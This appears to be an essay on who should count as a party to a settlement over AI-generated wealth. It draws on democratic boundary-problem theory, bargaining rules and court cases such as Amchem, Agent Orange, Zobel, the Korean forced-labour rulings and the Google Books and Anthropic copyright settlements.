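Under equal state shares, a Tuvaluan would get 145,000 times as much as an Indian, and even under the compromise, about 4,200 times as much. One share per person avoids this, but Tuvalu would then get $1.2 million a year, which would hardly pay for a team of experts at the negotiations, let alone sea walls. A small state may have costs that don't shrink with its population, which is a reason to give it some fixed amount, though not a share as large as India's.

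If states get equal shares, the result also depends on where borders lie. The 27 members of the European Union would have 14 per cent between them. If the settlement treated the EU as one party, there would be 167 parties, the EU would get 0.6 per cent, and every other country's share would rise by about 16 per cent. If the United Kingdom broke up into four countries, its people would get about four times as much.

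Many rules lie between one share per state and one per person. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, start from a few conditions that a fair rule might satisfy, including consistency, and derive a family of rules. In each rule, a group's bargaining power is proportional to *c*^α, where *c* is the number of members and α is a nonnegative constant. Groups have equal power when α is 0 and power proportional to their population when α is 1.

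At α = ½, power grows with the square root of population. India would get about 380 times as much as Tuvalu, and each member of the pair in the dollar example would get 29 cents, between the 25 cents under one rule and the 33 cents under the other. Chae and Moulin's conditions allow more than one value of α, so the parties would still have to agree on one, and India would want a higher value than Tuvalu would.

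### How far a list can be neutral

When α is 1, a group's power is the sum of its members' power, so people can merge or split without changing anyone's share. When α is less than 1, merging reduces the members' combined power, and when it is more than 1, merging increases it. A settlement meant to avoid rewarding people for how they group themselves should therefore give each person equal weight.

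Even so, equal weight per person is neutral only about how people are grouped. It gives the engineer who built a system the same share as someone who never used it, and it gives the United States about 4 per cent of the gains from an industry that it dominates. It also leaves open whether to count a country's citizens or its residents, whether to include people born after the signing, and how to treat copies of an AI system if they have claims.

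Neutrality is easier to achieve for losses. If every individual earns at least as much as before, then so does every group of individuals, whether that group is workers, a town, a company's owners, a country or humanity. A settlement that passes the test for the longest list therefore passes it for every shorter one. In the two-country example, moving 20 to the workers passes the test for every list, provided the money reaches those who lost it.

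This works only if income is what the parties care about. A government may object to a settlement that makes all its citizens richer if the settlement also leaves a rival state with much better weapons. The rule also needs a baseline, and the owners might still insist on the one in which they keep everything. Tracking 8.3 billion incomes would be impossible in practice, though a fund could come fairly close to the rule by guaranteeing each person's previous income up to some limit.

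Governments could sign such a settlement on everyone's behalf and still promise to compensate each person who lost income, rather than counting only each country's total gain or loss.

No similar test determines the shares. Protecting everyone from loss would take 20 of the 180 that owners gain in the example. The remaining 160 could go to the owners, or be split equally between the two countries or among all the people. Nobody would fall below today's income under any of these divisions, so they all pass the test for losses.

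## Who may decide who is on the list

Whoever draws up the list of parties can change everyone's share. Putting the list to a vote doesn't avoid this, because somebody must first choose the voters. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings described the problem in 1956, writing that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." The political scientist Frederick Whelan named it the boundary problem in 1983.

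Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* uses the example of Northern Ireland. A referendum on its future could take place in Northern Ireland alone, across the United Kingdom, or in the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic together. A unionist and a nationalist may both be committed democrats and still disagree about which vote would count.

The founders of a settlement over AI gains would face the same difficulty. Suppose nine governments set up a joint project and choose its later members, as Forethought proposes. A critic can ask who authorised the nine. The governments could submit their list to the 193 members of the United Nations, but Taiwan and stateless people have no vote there. They could instead hold a referendum of everyone alive, but someone would still have to set the voting age and write the question.

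Whelan concluded that democracy cannot settle its own boundaries. Arrhenius replies that democracy can be an ideal as well as a method of making decisions. Someone who wants to maximise happiness may follow a rule of keeping promises instead of calculating the effects each time, and still judge the rule by whether it promotes happiness. Founders may likewise have to write the first list without a vote, but an ideal of who should have influence would let other people judge that list and demand changes. The regress of votes about who may vote then ends with a reason, though people still have to agree on that reason.

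### Four tests for a place on the list

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Arrhenius supports it with a hypothetical US nuclear test whose fallout would drift over either Nevada or Mexico. If only Americans can vote, they will probably choose Mexico. An AI law that protected jobs in Ohio by shifting the losses to call centres in Manila would likewise harm people who had no vote on it.

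The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who must obey the resulting rules. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) traces it to campaigns for the vote. During the French Revolution, Olympe de Gouges argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. A US tax on AI companies binds those companies but not a translator in Manila, so this principle seems to give a shorter list.

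However, some laws bind people everywhere. Governments claim the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, even abroad, as the philosopher Robert Goodin notes in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). If a settlement forbade anyone to train a powerful AI model without permission, everyone in the world would have a claim to a say in that rule. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, since they think the all-subjected principle needs the other to supplement it anyway.

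A third test includes everyone who contributes to the gains, and a fourth includes everyone who can wreck the deal. The table applies all four tests to a settlement that taxes AI companies and forbids unauthorised training worldwide.

| | Affected | Subjected to the rules | Contributes | Can wreck the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder of a US AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Dutch government | Yes | Yes | Yes, through chip-making machines | Yes |
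| Translator in Manila | Yes | Only to the training ban | Probably, through training data | No |
| Herder in Niger who has never been online | Yes, if the money could go there | Only to the training ban | Hardly | No |

The contribution test suits people who think of the gains as earnings, but it would leave out the herder and most young children. The philosopher Laura Valentini's experience suggests another reason for giving someone a say. She is an Italian citizen who lived in Britain in 2016 and could not vote in the Brexit referendum. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, base her claim to a say on her contribution to British society. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, gives more weight to her having moved there expecting to keep her rights as an EU citizen, only for Britain to change the terms without her. She argues that when a contract changes, either all the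 parties should take part or the change should not affect the rights of those left out. By this reasoning, a country that gave up training large models in return for a share of the profits would have a claim to a say in any later change to that share, even if it had contributed no chips or engineers.

The wrecking test may identify whose consent a settlement needs in order to work, but it also rewards threats. A government that wanted a seat could build a large data centre outside the agreement and offer to close it. The translator has no such option, however much she loses. The test gives no reason to think that people who can wreck a settlement deserve more than she does.

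### Goodin's argument for including everyone

Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) takes the all-affected principle to its most demanding conclusion. He starts from the usual practice of letting people in the same country vote together, which makes sense because compatriots' actions tend to affect one another. But if these effects are the reason for voting together, a country's border is only a rough guide to who should do so.

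Nobody knows whom a decision will actually affect until it is made, so the seemingly natural rule of including only those people can't be used to decide in advance who may vote. Suppose a fund can spend $10 billion either on retraining American call-centre workers or on payments to poor families in Malawi. Only the group that receives the money would see its situation change, so under this rule only that group should have voted. The result of the vote would therefore determine who had been entitled to take part in it.

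Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any of the options could affect, which here means both the workers and the families. But whoever chose those two options could have proposed that the fund pay for a hospital in Peru instead, and leaving the hospital off the agenda affected Peruvians too. They therefore need a say over the agenda, and so does everyone else who might have benefited from another proposal. As Lagerspetz explains, a dollar spent on one purpose could always have been spent on another. Goodin concludes that, ideally, almost every person alive would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made.

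This sounds less absurd for AI gains, where the money could go to anyone alive, than for a school board in Waco, Texas, choosing its curriculum. Goodin accepts that the ideal is impractical and looks for the closest workable arrangement.

He also thinks that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz tests this with 1,000 people affected by a decision and a million who are not, and objects that the million may vote out of prejudice or for trivial reasons. Even random votes would not cancel exactly. If a million people tossed coins, the gap between the two sides would have a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so the affected group would lose about one time in six even if it was unanimous. If 50.1 per cent of the million voted against the group, it would always lose.

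Lagerspetz's main objection is that Goodin's conclusion leaves the boundary problem unsolved. People turned to the all-affected principle to decide where boundaries should go, and Goodin's version implies that ideally there would be none. Any workable settlement must leave some people out, and the ideal gives little help in choosing them. A council of the United States and China would represent about 1.75 billion people. A council of the hundred smallest states would include far more governments but far fewer people, and it is unclear which council comes closer to including everyone. Arrhenius's comparison with happiness is weaker here, because total happiness is measured on a single scale, while one list of parties can be more inclusive than another in some respects and less inclusive in others.

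### Protecting people without giving them a vote

Some decisions belong to one person, however much they affect others. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer matters to all of them, but hardly anyone thinks the five should vote on it. In the 2024 volume edited by Fung and Gray, the political theorist Anna Stilz adds that Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016. They outnumbered its students and faculty, so if they could have voted on admissions, they would probably have voted to admit themselves.

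Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that the principle protects only essential interests, chiefly people's interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives. A vote that imposed a husband on the woman would violate those interests. Stilz answers that the suitors also have an important interest in marrying the person they love, and concludes that they get no vote because the woman has the right to decide whom she marries.

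Stilz is persuasive about marriage, and an AI company can reasonably claim the same kind of right over whom it hires. But the parties to a settlement have to decide how far the company's rights extend, including whether it may keep all its profits. If the company cited those rights to exclude outsiders from that decision, it would be assuming an answer to the question the parties are supposed to decide.

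Stilz's distinction between considering people's interests and giving them a vote is useful for a settlement. Suppose factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia. If both populations vote on emissions, 30 million Peruvians can outvote 10 million Bolivians. An international regulator that heard the Bolivians' evidence and let them appeal might protect them better. In a world vote on AI gains, Malawi's people would have less than 0.3 per cent of the votes. A court that enforced a guaranteed payment could help them more than a vote would.

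Two papers criticizing the all-affected principle go further. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012) argues that when it seems wrong for a decision to affect people who had no chance to take part, the wrong can lie entirely in inequality rather than in their exclusion. If so, the Manila translator's real complaint is that AI's owners are so much richer and more powerful than she is, and a large enough transfer might answer it without giving her a vote. *Defining the demos* proposes keeping the voting group small and limiting what it may do to outsiders, much as the law lets individuals run their own lives but forbids them to injure others.

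Limits of this kind would work fairly well for losses. Congress could decide how to tax American AI companies, for example, as long as it compensated the foreign workers it harmed. But these limits would not help divide the remaining gains, because a country that keeps all the profit does not obviously injure anyone.

Money also does not remove the need to consult the people it is meant to help. Fung and Gray recount a case that Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich discuss in the same volume. The Gates Foundation helped to finance some $100 million of work on AIDS in Botswana. Deaths from the disease fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and deaths in childbirth increased sharply. Some critics blame the higher pay in AIDS programmes, which they say drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. People in Botswana had little chance to influence the foundation's choices. A charity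 that spent AI wealth without consulting its recipients could make similar mistakes. Saunders-Hastings and Reich think it would owe recipients influence even if it made no mistakes, because they consider it disrespectful to decide for competent adults what is good for them.

The political theorist Terry Macdonald offers what she calls a realist version of the all-affected principle, which starts from the bodies that already exercise power. In many industries, these include companies, charities and networks of regulators as well as governments. According to Fung and Gray, she thinks that people living near a mine should be able to bypass a government that serves the mining company and take part directly in regulating the company. But she would not give everyone a seat in every body, because she thinks a seat is worth having only if the body can advance the person's interests and other members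 are willing to help.

A place on an AI company's advisory panel might do little for the translator if the company's directors had to put profit first. She might gain more from an international translators' union that could negotiate with several companies. Macdonald's version is easier to put into practice than Goodin's, but she accepts that existing institutions reflect past injustice and that making them more inclusive could make an unfair arrangement harder to replace.

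### Influence in proportion to stake

A settlement could include many people without giving them equal influence. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that the weight of someone's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects them. Warren would also make claims proportional to the interests at stake, but besides votes he considers influence through courts, protests, advocacy groups and the freedom to leave.

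Weighting votes by stake answers the worry that billions of slightly affected people would outvote a few who could lose everything, but someone has to measure the stakes. Suppose a settlement would halve a translator's income of $30,000 and reduce a founder's fortune from $10 billion to $9 billion. In dollars, the founder loses about 67,000 times as much. In halvings, as in Drexler's argument from abundance, the translator loses 1 and the founder about 0.15, so the translator's vote would weigh between six and seven times as much as the founder's.

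Goodin warns that if people report their own stakes, they will exaggerate to get more votes. In his 2024 chapter he prefers a new tier of government above the state, with limited powers and one vote per person for its representatives. Equal votes are fair if the new body handles many different matters, because someone with little at stake in one will probably have more at stake in another. A body that dealt only with AI gains would not meet this condition, because a person who had lost a career to AI could have more at stake than a comfortable pensioner in nearly every vote.

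Without such a rule, those with less at stake tend to have more influence. Fung and Gray describe the philosopher Thomas Christiano's point that the party with the most at stake in a bargain usually has the least power over it. A worker who needs a wage to pay the rent cannot wait as long as a restaurant chain that needs one more cook. A country desperate for AI revenue would be in the worker's position.

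### The cost of requiring everyone's consent

Each new party makes agreement harder. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared two burdens that a voting rule places on members of a group. The first is the harm a person expects from decisions that others make over their objection. This harm falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and it reaches zero when everyone has a veto. The second is the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which rises as more people must consent and climbs steeply near unanimity.

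If *K* people out of *N* must agree, the group should raise *K* only as long as the protection from requiring one more person's consent outweighs the extra bargaining. A settlement might therefore require near-unanimity to cut a country's guaranteed payment but only a simple majority to choose an auditor.

This calculation takes the group as given. If nine founders chose the rule that burdened them least, they would ignore the harm to everyone outside the nine. Buchanan and Tullock's method can help a group choose a voting rule only after the group has decided by some other means who is on the list.

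Unanimity is harder to reach with more parties. Suppose each party accepts a draft with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. Two parties will both accept 98 per cent of the time (0.99²), nine will all accept 91 per cent of the time, and 193 will all accept only about 14 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁹³). For 193 parties to have even a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, each would have to accept with a probability of about 0.996.

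Real governments do not decide independently. If the United States and China both signed, many others would probably follow, which would make agreement more likely than the calculation implies. Strategic refusals would make it less likely. Suppose ten parties must all sign to create a gain of $100 billion, and nine have agreed to take $10 billion each. The tenth, which economists call a holdout, can demand $30 billion because the others get nothing without its signature. Every party has the same reason to sign last, and if all ten demand $30 billion, their demands total three times the gain.

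Representation reduces the number of signatures needed. If the 193 states formed ten blocs and each bloc accepted with a probability of 0.99, all ten would accept about 90 per cent of the time. But blocs only help if they can act without the consent of every member. Otherwise, a single state could still block the settlement by holding out within its bloc. A bloc may also get a smaller share than its members would have won by bargaining separately, a result known as the joint-bargaining paradox.

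Majority rule weakens holdouts because another party can take their place. With a two-thirds rule, 129 of the 193 states could pass a draft. If each state had a 0.7 probability of accepting, the draft would pass about 85 per cent of the time. But 129 states could also divide the gains among themselves and leave the other 64 with nothing. States could more safely give up a veto if they were guaranteed that no vote could push anyone below their baseline.

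Buchanan and Tullock thought that people might agree unanimously to a majority rule for later decisions, since nobody knows in advance how often they will be outvoted. That is plausible for a town council that will vote on hundreds of different matters, but less so for a world body that taxes AI companies, because the United States could predict which side it would be on.

### Legitimacy without everyone's consent

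In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane look for a standard, short of universal consent, for when an international body has the right to make rules and expect others to respect them. They do not think the consent of states is enough. Many governments do not represent their people, and a weak state may sign because refusing would be ruinous. Worldwide democracy is not available as an alternative.

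Under their alternative, a body should first have the continuing consent of democratic states. It should also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and broadly follow its own stated rules and goals. It should publish enough for outsiders to judge its work, and let them challenge both its decisions and the terms on which it is held accountable.

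Forethought's proposed AGI project might pass the test of benefits if the likely alternative was one country building AGI alone. It would have more trouble with consent, since nine rich countries cannot consent for democracies such as India and Brazil. It would also have to let outsiders challenge its accounts and membership rules. Anthropic's planned fund could in principle be legitimate without a vote of its recipients, but Anthropic would need to disclose much more than it has about who chooses the recipients and why.

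This standard is more practical than Goodin's, and it gives people left off the list some way to contest it. But Buchanan and Keohane intend legitimacy to be less demanding than justice, so a body could meet their conditions and still pay Malawi too little. Their standard helps people decide whether to cooperate with an institution while they are still arguing about the shares.

### Who takes part in AI governance

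*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, compared seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South and making up 61 per cent of the UN's members, took part in none. The initiatives dealt more with principles and safety than with money, but a settlement that drew its parties from the same meetings would start with a similar list.

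In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every UN member, and a scientific panel of 40 experts to inform it. Companies and civil society groups can also take part in the Dialogue. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue gives the 118 countries a regular place to discuss AI with the governments that had been meeting without them.

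The Dialogue lets these countries state their views but not block a settlement. It covers only non-military uses of AI, and its meetings produce a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. A delegate from Malawi can use it to ask for a share of AI profits, but the governments and companies that hold those profits can still reach a settlement without Malawi's consent.

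## How people left out have reopened settlements in court

People who can't block a settlement may still be able to challenge it in court later. Courts have ruled on disputed deals over asbestos, oil money, forced labour and books. In several of these cases, people the negotiators had left out got the deal overturned or won the right to sue despite it, though that right did not always bring them money.

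Several of the cases are American class actions, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. If a judge approves a settlement, it binds every member of the class who does not opt out by a deadline, even those who never heard of it. The named people must therefore provide adequate representation, which means their interests must not conflict with the rest of the class's.

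### People who were not yet ill

Asbestos can take as long as 40 years to make someone ill. In the early 1990s, 20 companies tried to settle with everyone who had been exposed to their asbestos products and had not yet sued, possibly millions of people. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997) describes how nine people and their families represented the whole group. More than half of the nine said they were already ill, and the others had no symptoms.

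The settlement set a range of payments for each disease and capped the number of claims the companies would pay each year. It did not adjust the payments for inflation. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, a $100,000 payment made after 40 years would buy only what $31,000 bought at the start. People without symptoms would get nothing for medical check-ups or distress, even in states whose law allowed such claims.

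The Supreme Court ruled that the nine could not represent such a class. People already ill want generous payments now, while those who may fall ill decades later need a large fund that keeps up with inflation. The Court found "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" for these groups. The trial judge had found the terms fair, but the Court did not think this was enough. A judge who sees only a finished bargain, with nobody arguing against it, can't easily tell what a separate representative might have won.

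The Court also doubted that any notice could reach such a class. A woman whose husband brought asbestos dust home on his overalls might ignore a newspaper advertisement because she did not know she had a claim. A translator who will lose her job to AI in ten years might ignore a notice today for the same reason.

People without symptoms kept their right to sue, but the ruling gave them no money. Suing was also slow, and a committee of judges had found in 1991 that the costs of asbestos cases were nearly twice what victims received. The Supreme Court accepted that a national compensation scheme might work better, but only Congress could create one. Two years later, in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999), the Court rejected another asbestos settlement, partly because people with conflicting interests again lacked separate representatives.

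Vietnam veterans challenged a settlement long after the courts had approved it. In 1984 the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, agreed to pay $180 million to settle the claims of all the veterans exposed to it. The fund paid only for deaths and disabilities that occurred by the end of 1994. According to Washington University's *Dow Chemical v. Stephenson*, the veterans who brought the later case learned they were ill only in the late 1990s, when the money was gone.

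A trial judge dismissed their lawsuits because the 1984 settlement had covered everyone. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that decision in 2001. It held that the people who agreed to the settlement had not adequately represented these veterans, because the settlement took away their claims and paid them nothing. The settlement therefore could not bind them. The Supreme Court split evenly over Daniel Stephenson's case in 2003, which left his victory in place but set no national precedent.

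The veterans had won only the chance to sue, and in 2008 the same court of appeals ruled against Stephenson and the other veterans who had joined him because the law protected the companies as military contractors that had made the herbicide for the government. Courts also quickly dismissed the claims of veterans who had opted out in 1984 for lack of reliable proof, according to FindLaw's *United States Supreme Court Hears Challenge to Twenty-Year Old Agent Orange Class*.

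### A separate representative and a reserve

Congress had already created a different solution in 1994 for asbestos companies in bankruptcy. Section 524(g) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company transfer present and future asbestos claims against it to a trust. Claimants must then seek payment from the trust and can no longer sue the company.

The company gets this protection only if the court appoints a legal representative for people who have not yet made a claim. The representative can negotiate the terms and object to them in court. At least 75 per cent of the present claimants who vote must also accept the plan, and the trust must be able to treat present and future claims in much the same way.

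Many trusts do this by paying the same percentage of every valid claim. Suppose a trust has $1 billion and expects claims of $2 billion from people who are already ill and $3 billion from people who will fall ill later. It can pay everyone 20 per cent, spending $400 million now and keeping $600 million in reserve. If nobody represented the later claimants, those already ill could collect 50 per cent of their claims, which would use up the whole $1 billion.

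The reserve will fall short if the forecast of later claims is too low. If later claims in this example came to $5 billion, the $600 million would cover 12 per cent of them, leaving aside any investment returns. Johns-Manville's bankruptcy was the model for the law, and its trust at first paid claims in full. The trust soon ran short of money and cut its payments to 10 per cent in 1995 and 5 per cent in 2001.

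An AI settlement could reserve money in the same way for people who lose their jobs after it is signed. They would need a representative independent of the workers who had already lost their jobs. Deciding who qualified would be harder, because a doctor can diagnose an asbestos disease but a company may lay off a translator for several reasons at once. AI companies would also have less reason to agree than asbestos companies, which paid into trusts to escape lawsuits they might lose. A worker whose job disappears usually has no legal claim against the company that built the AI system.

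### Children and newcomers in Alaska

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 ended Alaska Native peoples' claims to most of the state in return for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, mostly provided through new corporations they would own. In general, people with at least one-quarter Native ancestry who were alive on 18 December 1971 could enrol and receive 100 shares in a regional corporation. A child born the next day received none, though she might later inherit some from her parents.

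Congress, not a court, gave these younger people a way to get shares. Under amendments that became law in 1988, a corporation's shareholders may vote to issue shares to Alaska Natives born after the cutoff. Someone born in 1972 can therefore ask for shares but has no right to them. Shareholders of several corporations, including Arctic Slope and Sealaska, have voted to issue them, but others have not.

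Admitting younger people reduces the dividends of those who vote on it. If a corporation with 1,000 equal shareholders admits another 600 on the same terms, each original shareholder's part of the dividends falls by 37.5 per cent. Many Alaska Natives voted to admit younger people anyway, perhaps because the newcomers included their own children, whereas members of a worldwide AI fund would be voting mostly on whether to admit strangers' children.

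Newcomers had more success in court over Alaska's oil money. In 1980 the state decided to pay each adult resident a yearly dividend that grew with the time they had lived there since statehood in 1959. A resident of one year would get $50, while someone who had been there since 1959 would get $1,050 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Zobel v. Williams*, 1982). The Zobels, a couple who had lived in Alaska since 1978, sued under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection of the laws.

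Alaska argued that the plan would encourage careful management of the fund. If residents expected to share equally with a much larger population in 20 years, they might demand risky investments and rapid drilling to get more money now. The same could happen with an AI fund that kept admitting new members. But the Court found that Alaska's argument could not justify paying people for the years before 1980, since a law passed that year could not affect how anyone had behaved in 1965.

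The state also wanted to reward residents for their past contributions, but the Court held that this was not a legitimate purpose. If Alaska could base dividends on length of residence, it might do the same with university fees or taxes, dividing its citizens into "expanding numbers of permanent classes". The Court also called the state's argument ironic, quoting a state legislator who had pointed out that newcomers helped build the oil pipeline.

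Eight of the nine justices agreed that the plan was unconstitutional. Alaska then paid equal dividends, starting in 1982 with $1,000 for each eligible resident, including children. The Zobels got what they had asked for, which few of the other challengers did.

The ruling would make it hard for an American state to pay AI dividends based on residents' past contributions. It would not help people outside the state. A family in Ohio had no claim to Alaska's oil money, no matter how much of the oil it bought. The Court left open whether Alaska could have rewarded only the years of residence after the law took effect.

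### Workers whose government had settled for them

In 1965 Japan and South Korea signed an agreement on claims arising from Japan's colonial rule from 1910 to 1945. Japan provided $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans. The two governments declared that the claims of both countries and their nationals were "settled completely and finally".

South Korea spent most of the money on industry and infrastructure, including a steelworks at Pohang. In the 1970s it paid 300,000 won, about $620 at the time, for each of 8,552 conscripted workers who had died, but paid nothing to those who had survived.

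Four men who had worked for a Japanese steelmaker during the war sued its successor, Nippon Steel, in Seoul in 2005. Two of them had answered a 1943 newspaper advertisement that promised technical training, but instead did dangerous work in Osaka for little more than pocket money. On 30 October 2018 the Supreme Court of Korea ordered the company to pay 100 million won, about $88,000, for each of the four men, only one of whom was still alive.

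The majority held that the 1965 agreement covered debts and other financial claims, but not damages for inhumane treatment connected with an illegal occupation. One reason was that Japan had never accepted during the talks that its rule was illegal. Three other judges thought the agreement did cover the men's claims, but that South Korea had given up only its own right to pursue them against Japan, so the men could still sue. Two judges dissented because they thought the agreement prevented such lawsuits.

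The majority's reasoning would give little protection to citizens whose government signed a more explicit agreement. The three judges went further, distinguishing a government's power to settle its own dispute from a power to give up its citizens' claims. They still thought a treaty could end those claims if it said so clearly. A government might therefore be able to give up its citizens' right to sue foreign AI companies by signing an AI settlement with clear enough wording.

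Japan called the ruling unacceptable and insisted that the 1965 agreement had ended the matter. In 2019 it asked for arbitration under the agreement, but South Korea declined. That July Japan also tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make computer chips and displays. It cited security concerns, but many Koreans saw the controls as retaliation.

Nippon Steel did not pay, and in 2023 the South Korean government announced that a Korean foundation would pay the workers who had won in court, using donations from Korean companies. The steelmaker POSCO, which had built its Pohang works partly with money from Japan, gave 4 billion won. Most of the plaintiffs or their families eventually accepted, though some had at first refused because they wanted the Japanese companies to pay and apologize.

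South Korean courts continued to rule for other workers. In February 2024 one plaintiff collected 60 million won that the Japanese company Hitachi Zosen had deposited with a Korean court. This was the first money from a Japanese company under these rulings. But President Lee Jae-myung said in August 2025 that it would be undesirable to overturn past agreements with Japan.

Most of the money for the workers came from South Korea, whose government had signed the original deal on their behalf, and some came from a company that had gained from that deal. South Korea could probably have avoided much of the dispute by paying the survivors properly in the 1970s.

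### The Google Books and Anthropic settlements

Anthropic has settled a large claim over books it copied without permission. Google had tried to settle a similar dispute years earlier. By 2011 it had scanned more than 12 million books, many still in copyright, and authors and publishers had sued. The table compares the two deals.

| | Google Books | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Works covered | Millions of books | 482,460 listed books |
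| Payment for each book | $60 to $300, plus a share of later revenue | About $3,000 |
| Claims the owners gave up | Past scanning and future sales of whole books | Past copying for AI |
| Requests to opt out | About 6,800 | 350, covering 1,802 books |
| Result | Rejected in 2011 | Approved in 2026 |

The lawsuit against Google concerned scanning books and showing short extracts. The settlement would also have let Google sell access to whole out-of-print books unless their owners objected. In *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, Judge Chin (2011) refused to approve the settlement because it would have used a dispute over past copying to set up a future business. Foreign and academic authors had complained that the people representing them had different interests. For instance, an academic may care more about reaching as many readers as possible than a novelist who needs the sales.

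Chin suggested a settlement covering only people who chose to join. According to Conflict of Laws' *The SDNY Grants Google’s Motion to Dismiss the Google Book Search Case*, the two sides never reached such a deal, and in 2013 an appeals court overturned the decision that let the authors sue as a class. Google then won because the courts held that its scanning was fair use, which needs no permission. The objectors kept the right to decide whether Google could sell their books, but no author received the payments the settlement would have provided.

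Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from two pirate libraries. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, at least on the evidence so far. That August, before trial, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

The class included only owners of books on an agreed list. Each book needed a standard identification number and a US copyright registration by a set deadline. These rules left out many authors whose publishers had never registered their books. Several Italian publishers were among those who asked the court to broaden the class.

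The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) overruled every objection on 20 July 2026. People outside the class had no standing to object, but they could still sue because the settlement did not take away their claims. Class members gave up only claims over past copying, and may sue over what Anthropic's models produce or over later conduct. The same court's earlier *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) contrasted the settlement's larger payments with those in the Google deal, which it described as "rejected for releasing future claims".

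For many authors outside the class, the right to sue is worth little. US law generally allows statutory damages, which range from $200 to $150,000 a book, only for works registered in time. The owner of an unregistered book would have to prove an actual loss or show what Anthropic gained, and a lawyer is unlikely to take the case if the amount is only the price of one copy.

Some excluded authors may still be paid. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the publisher Macmillan admitted that it was largely to blame for some missing registrations and promised those authors what they would have received. Macmillan did so voluntarily, and authors whose publishers make no such promise have no similar remedy.

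Authors and publishers in the class also had to share the settlement money. For most books other than textbooks, each gets half by default if both hold rights. All three class representatives were authors or authors' companies. The judge who gave preliminary approval thought the lack of a publisher might become a problem, but nobody objected to the choice of representatives.

The even split made large publishers some of the biggest recipients. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 books on the list, could receive about $21 million. Many authors resented this because they thought the piracy had harmed them most.

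Class members who expected to do better in court could opt out. MLex's *Anthropic, co-founders face new US copyright infringement suit from 100 authors* (2026) reports that about 100 of them sued in June for up to $150,000 a book. An author who gives up $3,000 for a chance at $150,000 gains on average if that chance is above 2 per cent, ignoring legal costs. But a jury could award far less or nothing. The court also let the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew opt out late. Esquivel had suffered a stroke and could not understand the notice, which she said came without a Spanish translation.

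After the approval, two groups of lawyers appealed over fees in August, and a class member appealed partly because the settlement excluded unregistered books. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website in mid-November, the first payments were still expected to go out in the week of 23 November. They would cover about 70 per cent of each award, and the rest would follow after Anthropic's last payment into the fund.

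### Why some challenges succeeded

The asbestos claimants, the veterans and the Korean workers all had their own claims, which someone else had tried to settle for them. They argued that whoever settled the claims had no authority to give them up, or had interests that conflicted with theirs. The objectors to the Google deal also had something to lose, since the deal would have let Google sell their books without asking. The Zobels relied instead on a right to equal treatment by their own state.

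Authors outside the Anthropic class had a weaker objection because the settlement took nothing from them. Alaska Natives born after 1971 had lost a possible claim to land, but they could get shares only if Congress, and then older shareholders, allowed it. Courts have been much better at protecting rights people already hold than at giving them a share of new wealth.

A court would probably not help a translator in Manila whom Anthropic's public benefit fund left out, because she would have lost no legal right. She would have a much stronger case if a settlement also barred her from suing AI companies over the use of her work. Negotiators can therefore make a settlement over AI gains harder to challenge by taking fewer rights from people who get nothing, but this does not make the shares any fairer.

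### The case for finality

A company that settles pays mainly to end the dispute. If anyone unhappy with the result can reopen it, the company will offer less or go to trial. The Washington Legal Foundation (2003), which supported the companies in the Agent Orange case, argued that people should not be able to dispute again whether they were adequately represented once a trial court has fully considered the question and an appeals court has agreed. Gordon (2023) also argues that the 2001 Agent Orange ruling was wrong, because it conflicts with a federal law limiting what court rules may do.

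The foundation's rule would work well for people who knew about their claims at the time, but it is harder to defend for the veterans who fell ill later. In 1984 they had no illness and little reason to hire a lawyer, so the court that approved the deal could not hear from them about what they would lose. Time limits raise a similar difficulty for people who discover their claims late. They stopped Musk's claim against OpenAI, but he had at least known about the company's plans for years.

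A reserve can give a company much of the certainty it wants without ignoring later claimants. Suppose an AI company would pay $10 billion to end every claim for good, but sees a 20 per cent chance that people left out will reopen the deal and cost it another $15 billion, including $5 billion for lawyers and experts. The expected cost of reopening is $3 billion, so the company offers the first claimants only $7 billion. The later claimants would get $2 billion on average, but most likely nothing.

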